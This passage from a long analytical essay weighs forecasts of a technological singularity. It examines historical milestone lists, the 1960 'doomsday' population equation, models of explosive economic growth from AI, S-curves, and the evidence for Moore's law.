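Taken literally as a yearly rate, Korotayev's formula implies between five and six epochal milestones from 2000 to December 2026, more than the table gives. This reading gives too many because he measured each rate from the gap that follows a milestone. Applied the same way to the whole past, the formula would produce 40 milestones, compared with 27 on the list. If the formula is instead used to calculate one gap at a time from 1995, it predicts new milestones in 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026.

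In an earlier update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that no milestone had appeared on the first three dates predicted by the exponential trend, which were 2008, 2015 and 2018. In the 2022 paper he still saw nothing comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He expected the next milestone in about 2033, possibly a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and bioengineering.

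Modis later revised the list in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which counts AI as a milestone equal to the Internet, dates it to 2023, and moves the next one to 2050–2052. He takes this as further support for his S-curve, but AI arrived ten years earlier than the curve predicted. The gap from 1995 to 2023 is 28 years, shorter than the previous gaps of 45 and 50 years, so by his count the milestones were still speeding up, though more slowly than Korotayev's hyperbola requires. The corrected forecast of Bellina and colleagues comes closest, but one gap is weak evidence for preferring any of the curves.

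The peak of Modis's curve has moved too. His earlier fit put it in the 1990s and his new one puts it near 2023, in each case roughly when he did the analysis.

The results also depend heavily on how finely a compiler divides recent events. Modis's new entry combines AI, big data and social media, and an earlier one combines the transistor, the structure of DNA, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik. Someone who split these up could find enough milestones to satisfy Korotayev's formula, and the method doesn't rule that out.

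Kurzweil claimed that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, and he applied this to the 20th century too. His claim is a poor fit under any of these readings. Five doublings between 1900 and 1950 would have made the gaps 32 times shorter. On the list he reproduced in his book, the gap that began in 1900 is 50 years and the gap that began in 1950 is 45.

### Would the line look the same in any century?

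People who remember recent events in more detail than distant ones will tend to make lists that seem to show acceleration, whether or not anything has accelerated. Suppose someone picks four events as the most important in history, and they happened 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago. The gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years. Each gap is 90% of the time from the earlier event to the present, so plotting the gaps against those times gives a straight line. Someone in 1500 who chose events from 500, 1400, 1490 and 1499 would have drawn the same line. Both lists imply that the rate of change rises along a hyperbola and becomes infinite on the date the list was made.

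Past calculations fit this suspicion fairly well. Panov first presented his list in November 2003 and calculated that the singularity would come in 2004. Korotayev also mentions the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 derived two dates from human history, 1921 and 2025. The first was only twelve years away, but a bias towards the recent past would not explain the second.

The writer Kevin Kelly generalized the objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on The Technium that he reposted twenty years later. He argued that the chart would show the singularity arriving in whatever year it was drawn, whether 1800 or 3006, and he called the singularity a mirage that moves along with us.

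Kelly's argument is right about exponential curves, which have no special date, and about compilers who recall fewer events the further back they look. It does not hold for a true hyperbola, whose end date is the same no matter when the observer looks. Modis's list allows a rough check. If each gap equals the remaining time divided by 2.054, as in Korotayev's formula, then the last four gaps that ended before 1800 give singularity dates of 2166, 1611, 2411 and 2106. These dates are useless as forecasts, but they do not cluster around 1800 as the argument would suggest. The check is incomplete because Modis chose the events with two more centuries of hindsight than a compiler in 1800, who would probably have added recent events that nobody now regards as major milestones.

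Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that his metaphor refers to a black hole's event horizon, beyond which it is hard to see, not to a point of infinity. His answer does not show that the milestones point to a particular date.

The journalist Kevin Drum accepted most of Kurzweil's case for machine intelligence, but wrote in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) that the chart "cheats" by stopping about 30 years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions were arriving about a week apart.

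Part of the missing stretch has an innocent explanation. A milestone cannot be plotted until the next one has happened, so the Web could not appear without a successor. But the personal computer came some 30 years before the book, and the Web followed 14 years later. By the same proportion, something equally important should have followed the Web within seven or eight years, and Kurzweil's chart includes no such milestone.

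Kurzweil replied to Drum that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that this one shows only that change has accelerated in the past. He is right that such a time axis can never reach the present, let alone the future, because it runs through ten years ago, one year ago, a tenth of a year ago and so on without end. He added that a trend can be extended if it is exponential on an ordinary time axis. But his book contains a second version of the Countdown chart with that kind of axis, and on it the points fall almost vertically at the right-hand edge. By his own test, the milestones don't support a forecast, so the chart's name wrongly implies one.

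### Do independent lists settle the matter?

Kurzweil responds to the charge that he chose events selectively mainly by arguing that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". He plotted fifteen lists together, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, and they form one thick band with the same slope. Two of the fifteen are Modis's, so the lists are not all independent, but most come from people with no interest in a singularity.

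Korotayev gives a stronger version of this answer. Modis, in Geneva, and Panov, in Moscow, worked without knowing of each other's projects and used entirely different sources. As a result, only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists, and the lists have little in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about both lists and began to take them seriously only when he found that nearly the same formula fitted each.

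However, two compilers can work independently and still share a bias. Both men looked back from about 2000 and traced a path that leads to themselves. The biologist PZ Myers pointed out that the ancestry of cows has taxonomic divisions much like those on Kurzweil's chart, so the cow lineage kept pace with the primate lineage for the first few billion years. Kurzweil's labels include the class of mammals, the primates, the superfamily of apes, the family of hominids, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. Each group lies inside the one before and is therefore younger. Anyone who follows a single lineage through ever narrower groups will find dates that approach the present, whatever the speed of evolution.

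Even the similarity between the constants, 2.05 and 1.89, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the constant mainly reflects how many milestones a compiler picks for each tenfold stretch of time. Two people who each summarize billions of years in 20 to 27 entries will get similar values.

Modis's 2025 milestones are also not fully independent evidence. He sorted 128 events into bins that grow geometrically wider with age and turned the peaks into 14 milestones, a method that favours even spacing on a logarithmic axis. One of his four main lists came from ChatGPT, whose training text includes the same histories that earlier compilers used. He emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, but the few scientists who contributed saw his list first and suggested only one or two additions each. Outside this debate, TeacherVision's *The 100 Most Significant Events of the Last Thousand Years*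 includes an apology for leaning towards the West and the twentieth century, because "we are all prisoners of our own history".

Population estimates offer a check on acceleration that does not rest only on a compiler's memory. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who compared Panov's human-era milestones with estimates of world population. From one milestone to the next, population grew on average by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8, and the time between milestones shrank by about the same factor. One would expect this pattern if more people produce more inventions and better technology feeds more people. The comparison supports a real acceleration during human history, though Panov still chose the milestones, and it does not cover the billions of years before people existed.

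Modis raised the selection problem himself in 2012, when he published, over an editor's objections, a passage asking whether the crowding of milestones might be "simply a matter of perception". People's memory of distant events fades, and that would be enough to explain the crowding. Modis now answers that the most important events are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short and too well documented for others to have been missed.

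The first half of this answer is persuasive for the broad contrast. Historians have not overlooked a dozen Old Stone Age inventions as important as the steam engine, and no reasonable list would give 50,000 years of that period as many major changes in technology as the past 200 years. The second half is weaker because the curves diverge over the last few entries, where a compiler has the least hindsight. Modis also went from seeing no new milestone to dating one to 2023, without any change in his method that would justify it.

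## What do population and economic growth show?

Lists of milestones depend on their compilers' choices. Population and economic output are measured in units, so it is easier to tell when a forecast about them is wrong. One famous forecast, which used the same kind of curve that Korotayev fitted to milestones, reached its final date in November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

The journal *Science* published the forecast in 1960 under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Newspapers and magazines around the world took it up, as MacEachern recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026). Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. With N as the number of people and t as the calendar year, they found

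N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the hyperbola C/(T − t). The curve typically differs from the estimates by about 7%. It becomes infinite at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years, so the exact day meant nothing. 13 November was the birthday of the first author, the physicist Heinz von Foerster, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), "It was a joke," in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

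In population models, growth often slows as numbers rise, producing an S-curve that fits fruit flies in a milk bottle reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people, unlike flies, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming hazards. In their model, the growth rate therefore rises with population. They found a fit in which each additional billion people adds about half a percentage point to annual growth.

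The end date also looked stable. They calculated that Charlemagne, using their formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Kelly's objection that a singularity moves along with the observer doesn't apply to a curve like this. The formula fails for the distant past, since it dates the first human to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

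On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half the time left before the curve goes to infinity. The formula therefore predicts that the population would take about 33 years to double from 1960, but only about 5 years from 2016. The table compares the formula's predictions with rounded United Nations population estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Next doubling, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
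| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 33 years |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 26 years |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 18 years |
| 2016 | 18 billion | 7.5 billion | 5 years |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 5 months |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987, Umpleby published a paper called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy only around 1993, while TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) dates the end of the close fit to the late 1970s.

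Both dates make sense, because the growth rate fell below the formula's prediction more than fifteen years before the total population did. The formula implies annual growth of 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1980. But the population was already larger than the formula predicted and stayed so until about 1994, so the total alone would not have revealed the change until then.

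Several writers reassessed von Foerster's paper as the date approached. In *Science*, Javier Birchenall published "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, agrees with Birchenall's account of the model's early successes and final failure, but objects that he overlooks the paper's irony. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says that von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

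The paper supports Rocha. It ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and estimates that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The global birth rate has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level, according to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026). IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that finds humanity is probably below replacement fertility for the first time. Von Foerster and colleagues had thought such a mechanism would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and mentioned heavy taxes on large families as one proposal. Cohen attributes the decline to people choosing to have fewer children.

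DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, says von Foerster expected human ingenuity to keep the world mostly fed, at a time when the usual fear was famine. Von Foerster and his colleagues were right about food, but their 1960 population forecast failed even though technology kept up with the need for it.

### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped

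The economist Michael Kremer explained the curve in 1993 with a feedback loop: more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. In its simplest form, his model has two equations. Let A be the level of technology, measured by the number of people it can feed, and let g be a constant:

N = A

dA/dt = gAN

In the first equation, population always grows to the limit that food allows. In the second, technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to population, on the assumption that each person is equally likely to invent something and everyone can use every invention. Together they give dN/dt = gN², whose solution is a hyperbola. Kurzweil's model of computing becomes the same equation if spending rises with knowledge.

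Kremer found that population tended to grow faster when it was larger, over roughly a million years. He also had a test that depends less on ancient population figures. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger a region was, the further it should have advanced by the time Europeans reached the others, and Kremer found this pattern. But there are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

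The loop broke because families had fewer children as they became richer, so better technology no longer meant more people. In the model, the first equation stops holding, while the second can remain true. If N levels off, technology grows exponentially, at the constant rate gN, rather than hyperbolically, even if people remain as inventive as ever.

Including population figures up to 2023 also weakens the link Kremer found between a larger population and faster growth, according to TechSpot. The added years are a tiny part of the record, but they strongly affect the result because they contain the largest populations. They are also the best measured.

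### From population to output

Economic output could keep accelerating after population growth slowed, because each person can produce more. Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* reports that output once took centuries to double and has recently doubled about every 20 to 25 years.

In 2020, David Roodman of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of dates for when output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman didn't expect this to happen, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and might speed up sharply again, most plausibly through AI.

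Recent decades fit this pattern poorly. If output followed a simple hyperbola that reached infinity in 2047, it would be growing by nearly 5% a year in 2026 and by 10% in 2037. World output did grow by about 5% a year in the 1960s, but it now grows by about 3%, so, like population, it seems to have stopped following the curve.

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different pattern of growth. He divided the past two million years into three exponential eras of hunting, farming and industry, each growing roughly a hundred times faster than the last. His account contains no mathematical singularity but allows for another jump. He suggested that a new era could begin within a century and double output in a matter of days, though he considered the evidence weak. History contains only two such transitions, too few to establish how large the next jump would be or when it would come.

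Hyperbolic growth and a series of exponentials differ mainly in the long periods between transitions. Hyperbolic growth should have sped up gradually during the farming era, whereas in Hanson's account growth stayed roughly constant until industry took over. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2020 essay that the data for that era are too poor to settle the question, since estimates of ancient population are largely guesswork. He thought the Industrial Revolution might well have been a distinct event rather than the latest part of a smooth curve.

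The evidence may also be circular. According to TechSpot, estimates of early populations combine limited archaeological evidence with assumptions about technology, land use and population density. If researchers assume that better tools supported more people, their estimates will tend to show that pattern. Garfinkel's doubts don't affect the large contrast between the Stone Age and the present, but they remove most of the support for a precise curve and for any date obtained by extending it.

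### Could AI restore the feedback?

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *1960* (Alexander, 2019) that slower population growth cancelled the singularity by breaking the loop in which wealth produced more people, and that AI could close the loop and revive the singularity by turning money into non-human researchers.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the economic arguments in 2023, start from the fact that an economy can accumulate machines but can't accumulate people in the same way. Suppose that AI systems can do all the work that people do. Let L be the number of machine workers, s the share of output that their owners reinvest in more of them, and A the output of each one, measured in machine workers that it would pay for. Ignoring wear, the workforce grows at the rate

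dL/dt = sAL

If each machine worker produces twice its own cost in a year, and owners reinvest 15% of output in more machines, the workforce grows by 30% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* cites 30% as Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for "explosive" growth. At that rate, about ten times the historical one, output would double every two to three years.

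This is still exponential growth. It becomes hyperbolic if the machines also do research, because A then rises as well. If dA/dt = gAL, as in Kremer's second equation, A and L eventually grow in proportion to each other, and dA/dt becomes roughly sA², which makes A infinite at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth requires research to keep producing gains as technology advances, and whether AI research itself could lead to runaway progress depends on the same condition. Very fast exponential growth requires only that machines can replace people throughout the economy and cost little enough to repay the investment quickly.

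Erdil and Besiroglu considered explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. Some people in the industry go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise growth to something like 10–15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, recommends planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s (both cited in Moll and Imas, 2026, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*).

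The economists Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest thinking about how rich people will be before choosing a growth rate. Over 15 years, incomes double at 4.7% a year and rise tenfold at 16.6%, which would make them a hundred times higher after 30 years. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline and note that even this would be massive.

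They don't dispute that a standard textbook model produces explosive growth once machines replace labour, but they write that five assumptions would all have to hold in practice. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates. Somebody would have to buy the extra output and invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave the gains intact. Finally, automated research would have to make technology itself grow explosively.

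The fifth assumption seems stronger than double-digit growth requires, because machine workers can multiply quickly without any improvement in technology, as the first equation shows. The other four are harder to dismiss. Moll has also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033, but he could win that bet even if growth reached 10%.

### What if a few tasks stay slow?

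The most developed economic case against an explosion concerns bottlenecks. Suppose that making a product takes a hundred tasks of equal length, and that more of one task can't make up for less of another. If machines do half of the tasks instantly and at no cost, workers can spend all their time on the other half, and output doubles. If machines do 90 tasks, output rises tenfold. Output becomes unlimited only when machines do all hundred.

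Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They drew on the economist William Baumol, who observed that activities with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending as everything else becomes cheaper. They showed that this effect can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly all the work, and can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

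*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies a model of such "weak links" to the US economy. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti (2026) put the historical pace of automation at around 2% of the remaining tasks each year. In the hundred-task example, that pace would raise output by about 2% a year. Growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 23% of the remaining tasks every year. The example is more extreme than their model because it allows no substitution between tasks, but it shows how strongly growth depends on the pace of automation. The 2% figure is also rough. They made the measurement with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and call it "heroic".

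Their results vary greatly with the assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites two of them, that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, which in effect extends Moore's law to everything, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, considers even this too slow and expects growth of at least 30% a year by then, because automation will come earlier than Jones will consider.

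The weak-links model therefore can't settle the dispute by itself, but it shows that very rapid progress in some tasks is compatible with modest growth overall. Evidence that AI can write software or prove theorems thus isn't enough to predict explosive economic growth. The important evidence would be how quickly the number of tasks that still need people is shrinking, and nobody has measured that well.

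### What would an approaching economic singularity look like?

In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) revives an argument about spending on computing from his review of Kurzweil's book two decades earlier. The argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to a fall in price. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, their spending stays the same and the elasticity is one. If they buy three times as much, spending rises by half. If they buy only 50% more, spending falls by a quarter.

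If the elasticity is above one, computing takes up an ever larger share of the economy, and overall growth approaches the pace of Moore's law. If it is below one, computing becomes almost free and its contribution to growth fades. Steady growth of about 3% continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. Posting as John Q (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, he suggested that it might stay there because many problems may eventually resemble weather forecasting, where exponentially cheaper computing brings only linear progress.

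Quiggin's argument doesn't rule out a singularity, despite the title of his October post. It makes steady growth seem fragile, because a modest change in demand could cause growth to accelerate or slow. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) applies the argument to the current boom and finds it somewhat more plausible that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving others largely unaffected, though he says nobody can tell for sure.

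In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus turned similar reasoning into a set of tests. In his model, a singularity depends mainly on how easily computing can replace ordinary labour and materials. If it can replace them easily enough, economic statistics should show signs of an approaching singularity well in advance. Productivity growth should rise, computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital rather than workers. Some of these measures were moving in the predicted direction, but productivity growth had been weak for years, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

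His tests are best at detecting a gradual acceleration that is already under way. If output follows a hyperbola, it grows by 2% a year 50 years before the end date, 2.5% at 40 years and 5% at 20 years. A long productivity slump is therefore evidence against such an acceleration, though recessions and measurement errors could hide its early stages. The tests are much less able to detect the kind of jump Hanson describes. If growth took off only once machines could do nearly all work, the statistics might look ordinary until shortly before it happened.

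## Do technologies keep improving exponentially, or do they level off?

World population followed a steep curve for centuries and then departed from it. Modis (2012), who fitted an S-curve to historical milestones, argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every exponential in the real world is the early part of an S-curve, which would mean that every technology eventually levels off too. If so, the argument for an inevitable singularity fails at its second step, the claim that the curve will continue.

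The S-curve comes from a simple law of growth, the logistic equation. A rumour spreads slowly at first, when few people can pass it on, and slowly again at the end, when few people remain to hear it. It spreads fastest in between. With X as the level reached, M as the ceiling and a as a constant,

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

The solution is X = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t0))), where t0 is the date when X reaches half the ceiling M. Long before t0, this is almost the same as the exponential Me^(a(t − t0)). When X has reached a share p of the ceiling, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by a fraction p/(1 − p).

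| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is too high by | Ceiling, as a multiple of the present level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 20 |
| 9.1% | 10% | 11 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Modis considers a 15% gap between an exponential and an S-curve too large to overlook. The gap reaches that size at 13% of the ceiling, when about sevenfold growth remains. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis concluded that any trend that now seems exponential and about to explode can grow only by another factor of 7 to 10.

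### How far away could the ceiling be?

The table doesn't support that conclusion. If nobody can see a bend yet, the ceiling must be at least seven or eight times the present level, but it could be a million times higher.

Measurement error makes the ceiling even harder to find. If measurements are off by 10%, a departure from exponential growth smaller than 10% cannot be distinguished from error, so a ceiling more than about eleven times the present level cannot be detected. An exponential that doubles every two years grows that much in seven years. A record that fits an exponential up to today is therefore compatible with either a slowdown within the decade or another century of growth.

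Averaging many independent measurements would reveal a somewhat more distant ceiling. But analysts also have to estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly flatter exponential can fit the start of the slowdown. In Modis's example, an exponential fitted cumulative US oil production about as well as an S-curve did until 1951. By then, cumulative production had reached around 20% of the ceiling he estimated, so only fivefold growth remained.

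His fits to world population show how uncertain an early estimate can be. An S-curve fitted to the years since 1900 levels off during this century. He also fitted one to the years since the time of Christ, and gave its ceiling as 1.75 trillion people, in about 2700. He wrote that this second curve had reached 23% of its ceiling, but that would make the ceiling about 26 billion. He estimated that such a ceiling could be off by up to 75% in either direction.

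The maximum of tenfold growth comes from a separate rule. Modis holds that nothing can seriously affect society before it reaches about 10% of its final size, just as a rabbit can still eat a tree while it is a seedling. But he put the microprocessors of the time at around 12.5% of their ceiling, with transistor counts doubling every two years, so microprocessors had passed 10% less than a year before. His rule therefore implies that computers had no serious effect on society until about 2011, when in fact they had one well before then.

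### How Modis's forecasts turned out

S-curves have sometimes predicted a ceiling well. Modis fitted one to the share of US deaths caused by AIDS, using data up to 1988, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths in the 1990s, and the actual figures followed it until about 1995. Better medication then brought deaths down.

His forecast for the Internet did much worse. In a 2005 analysis that he repeated in 2012, Modis said that Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected it to grow from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, now use the Internet. Even if that includes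 everyone in the United States and the European Union, about 73% of people elsewhere must also be online.

The same agency puts internet use at 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, according to *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, Wang's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Only the poorest countries are still below Modis's 33% ceiling. Modis did not expect the ceiling to be permanent, because he thought a new S-curve would begin after about a decade of slow growth. But if the next S-curve can rise above the ceiling, the ceiling doesn't limit the long-term trend.

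Modis fitted a curve to transistor counts that reaches its ceiling by the late 2020s, at no more than eight times the count when he wrote. The newest chip on his graph, Intel's Poulson processor, had 3.1 billion transistors, which puts the ceiling at about 25 billion at most. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion. The two chips are of different kinds, but between them the count doubled about every two and a quarter years, close to the usual version of Moore's law. Transistor counts could still level off when he predicted, but they have already passed his ceiling.

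Two smaller forecasts also failed. Modis expected new versions of Windows to appear at ever shorter intervals after Windows XP, until the series ended in the late 2020s. But Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had. He also expected US economic growth to slow progressively from 2013. Growth averaged about 2.5% a year over the next eleven years, compared with about 1.9% over the previous eleven, which included the financial crisis.

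S-curves work best when something fixed limits the growth, such as the number of people an epidemic can reach. Even though Internet use cannot exceed 100% of the population, Modis still placed its ceiling far too low. The performance of a technology often has no known limit near its present level, so forecasters have to estimate the ceiling from the data alone.

### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil agrees that any single technology follows an S-curve. Kurzweil replied to the objection that a new technology takes over as the old one approaches its limit, so that a series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. He counted five generations of computing hardware:

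1. the electromechanical calculators that processed the US census of 1890
2. the relay-based machines that British codebreakers used in the Second World War
3. vacuum tubes, as in the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952
4. separate transistors, as in the computers of the first space launches
5. integrated circuits, the only generation that Moore's law describes

He expected three-dimensional circuits to come sixth. He thought that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but that this limit would not affect it this century.

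This description of the past is fairly uncontroversial. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on computing and genome data, also describes decades of exponential improvement in computer hardware as several S-curves on top of one another. A smaller handover of this kind happened within the fifth generation. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* recounts that processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004. Manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip instead, and the number of transistors kept growing. Kurzweil's 2005 book had projected that clock speeds would rise until 2016, but real chips fell far short.

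Modis's example of US oil shows how a new technology can restart growth after an S-curve looked complete. According to his curve, annual production should only fall after the midpoint, but it more than doubled between 2010 and 2023 because drilling companies had learned to extract oil from shale.

Modis replies to Kurzweil that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He gives the example of the stable chemical elements, whose discovery came in four waves over three centuries and then ended. He also expects slow growth between one curve and the next, and for microchips he predicted a lull of about twenty years, ending around 2030. The thirtyfold rise in transistor count from Poulson to the M3 Max happened during this supposed lull.

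Modis estimates how complete the larger curve is from how long each generation of a product lasts. Generations are longest in the middle of the curve and shorter towards both ends. He writes that if a computer maker's models change three times as often as they used to, the technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil concludes from the same kind of evidence, shrinking intervals between major changes, that progress is accelerating. Shorter intervals indicate exhaustion only if we already know that the larger curve has a ceiling and that the midpoint has passed.

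Kurzweil's reply has a similar weakness. Computing moved successfully to new kinds of hardware four times, but he chose it as his main example because it had improved for so long. The airspeed record, by contrast, has stood since 1976, although no physical limit prevented faster planes. Satellites took over much of the work of the fastest spy planes, and the supersonic airliner Concorde was too expensive to run.

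Modis expects computing power to level off when demand for more runs out, as it has for faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. He predicts that it will end up at least 25 orders of magnitude below the 10^50 calculations per second that Kurzweil foresees. But that would still allow up to 10^25, equivalent to a billion human brains on Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 each, so computing power could level off too late to prevent machines from overtaking people.

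### Has computing improved exponentially?

Moore's law is the standard example of exponential progress, but people have used the name for several different claims. Tuomi traced these changes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote that the number of components on chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and predicted a doubling every two years. By the 1980s, people described the law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months, and in the 1990s they extended it to processor power and then to computing power per dollar.

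Tuomi also questioned the evidence that had seemed to confirm Moore's first prediction of 65,000 components by 1975. Moore calculated that chips had become 20 times larger and 32 times denser since 1959, which accounts for 640 components. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to clever circuit design. But the chip he used as his example stored only 16,384 bits, and he plotted it at about 32,000 components on his own graph. Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid". The economist Arnold Kling, summarizing Tuomi's data, put the real doubling time at perhaps three years under any version of the law.

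In his reply in 2003, Kurzweil compared two computers. The one he had used at MIT in 1967 cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. He had recently paid $2,000 for one that ran a billion per second. If the first cost $4 million, computing per dollar had improved 8 million times, doubling about every 19 months before adjusting for inflation. If it had doubled every three years, it would have improved only about 4,000 times.

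Kurzweil was therefore right that the improvement was enormous, but he misread Tuomi as saying that progress was linear. Rieber attributes the quarrel to their different uses of "exponential". Tuomi meant growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used the word much more loosely. Comparing two computers gives only the average rate of improvement between their dates, and the actual rate could have varied widely in between.

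A more careful test came from the Santa Fe Institute. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each measured both with and without its cost. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting machines and fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter λ:

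y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β are constants. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, performance grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite at a finite date. In all six series, λ was clearly below zero, so the doubling times had been shrinking.

This supports Kurzweil's claim that computing progress curves upward even on a logarithmic scale, and it comes from data he did not choose. It doesn't specifically support his double exponential. Nagy and colleagues compared the double exponential with the hyperbolic curve above and with two ordinary exponentials joined at a single change of pace. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbolic curve on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than it on four. The differences were too small to choose between the curves,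 which imply very different futures. If the pace changed only once, perhaps around the Second World War as the economist William Nordhaus had suggested, the acceleration is already over. The hyperbolic curve must stop fitting at some point, because no machine can be infinitely fast.

Several measures have since slowed. For two decades, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of memory chips every three years. From 1998 they doubled it every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it only once, according to figures that Rieber quotes. Hard drive prices fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed some of the factories in 2011. Prices then stayed fairly flat for at least the next few years. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially when Rieber wrote. Kurzweil usually emphasizes that measure, which is the most relevant to his argument, but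 his broader claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially is false.

### Forecasts for 62 technologies

A curve that fits past data well may still predict badly, so a fairer test is to hide the later data and try to forecast them. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* for the cost of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer. They fitted six proposed laws to the data available at various past dates, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

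Of these laws, Wright's law made the best forecasts, and a generalized Moore's law was close behind. Moore's law, in this form, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles, because makers learn from experience. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again did only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

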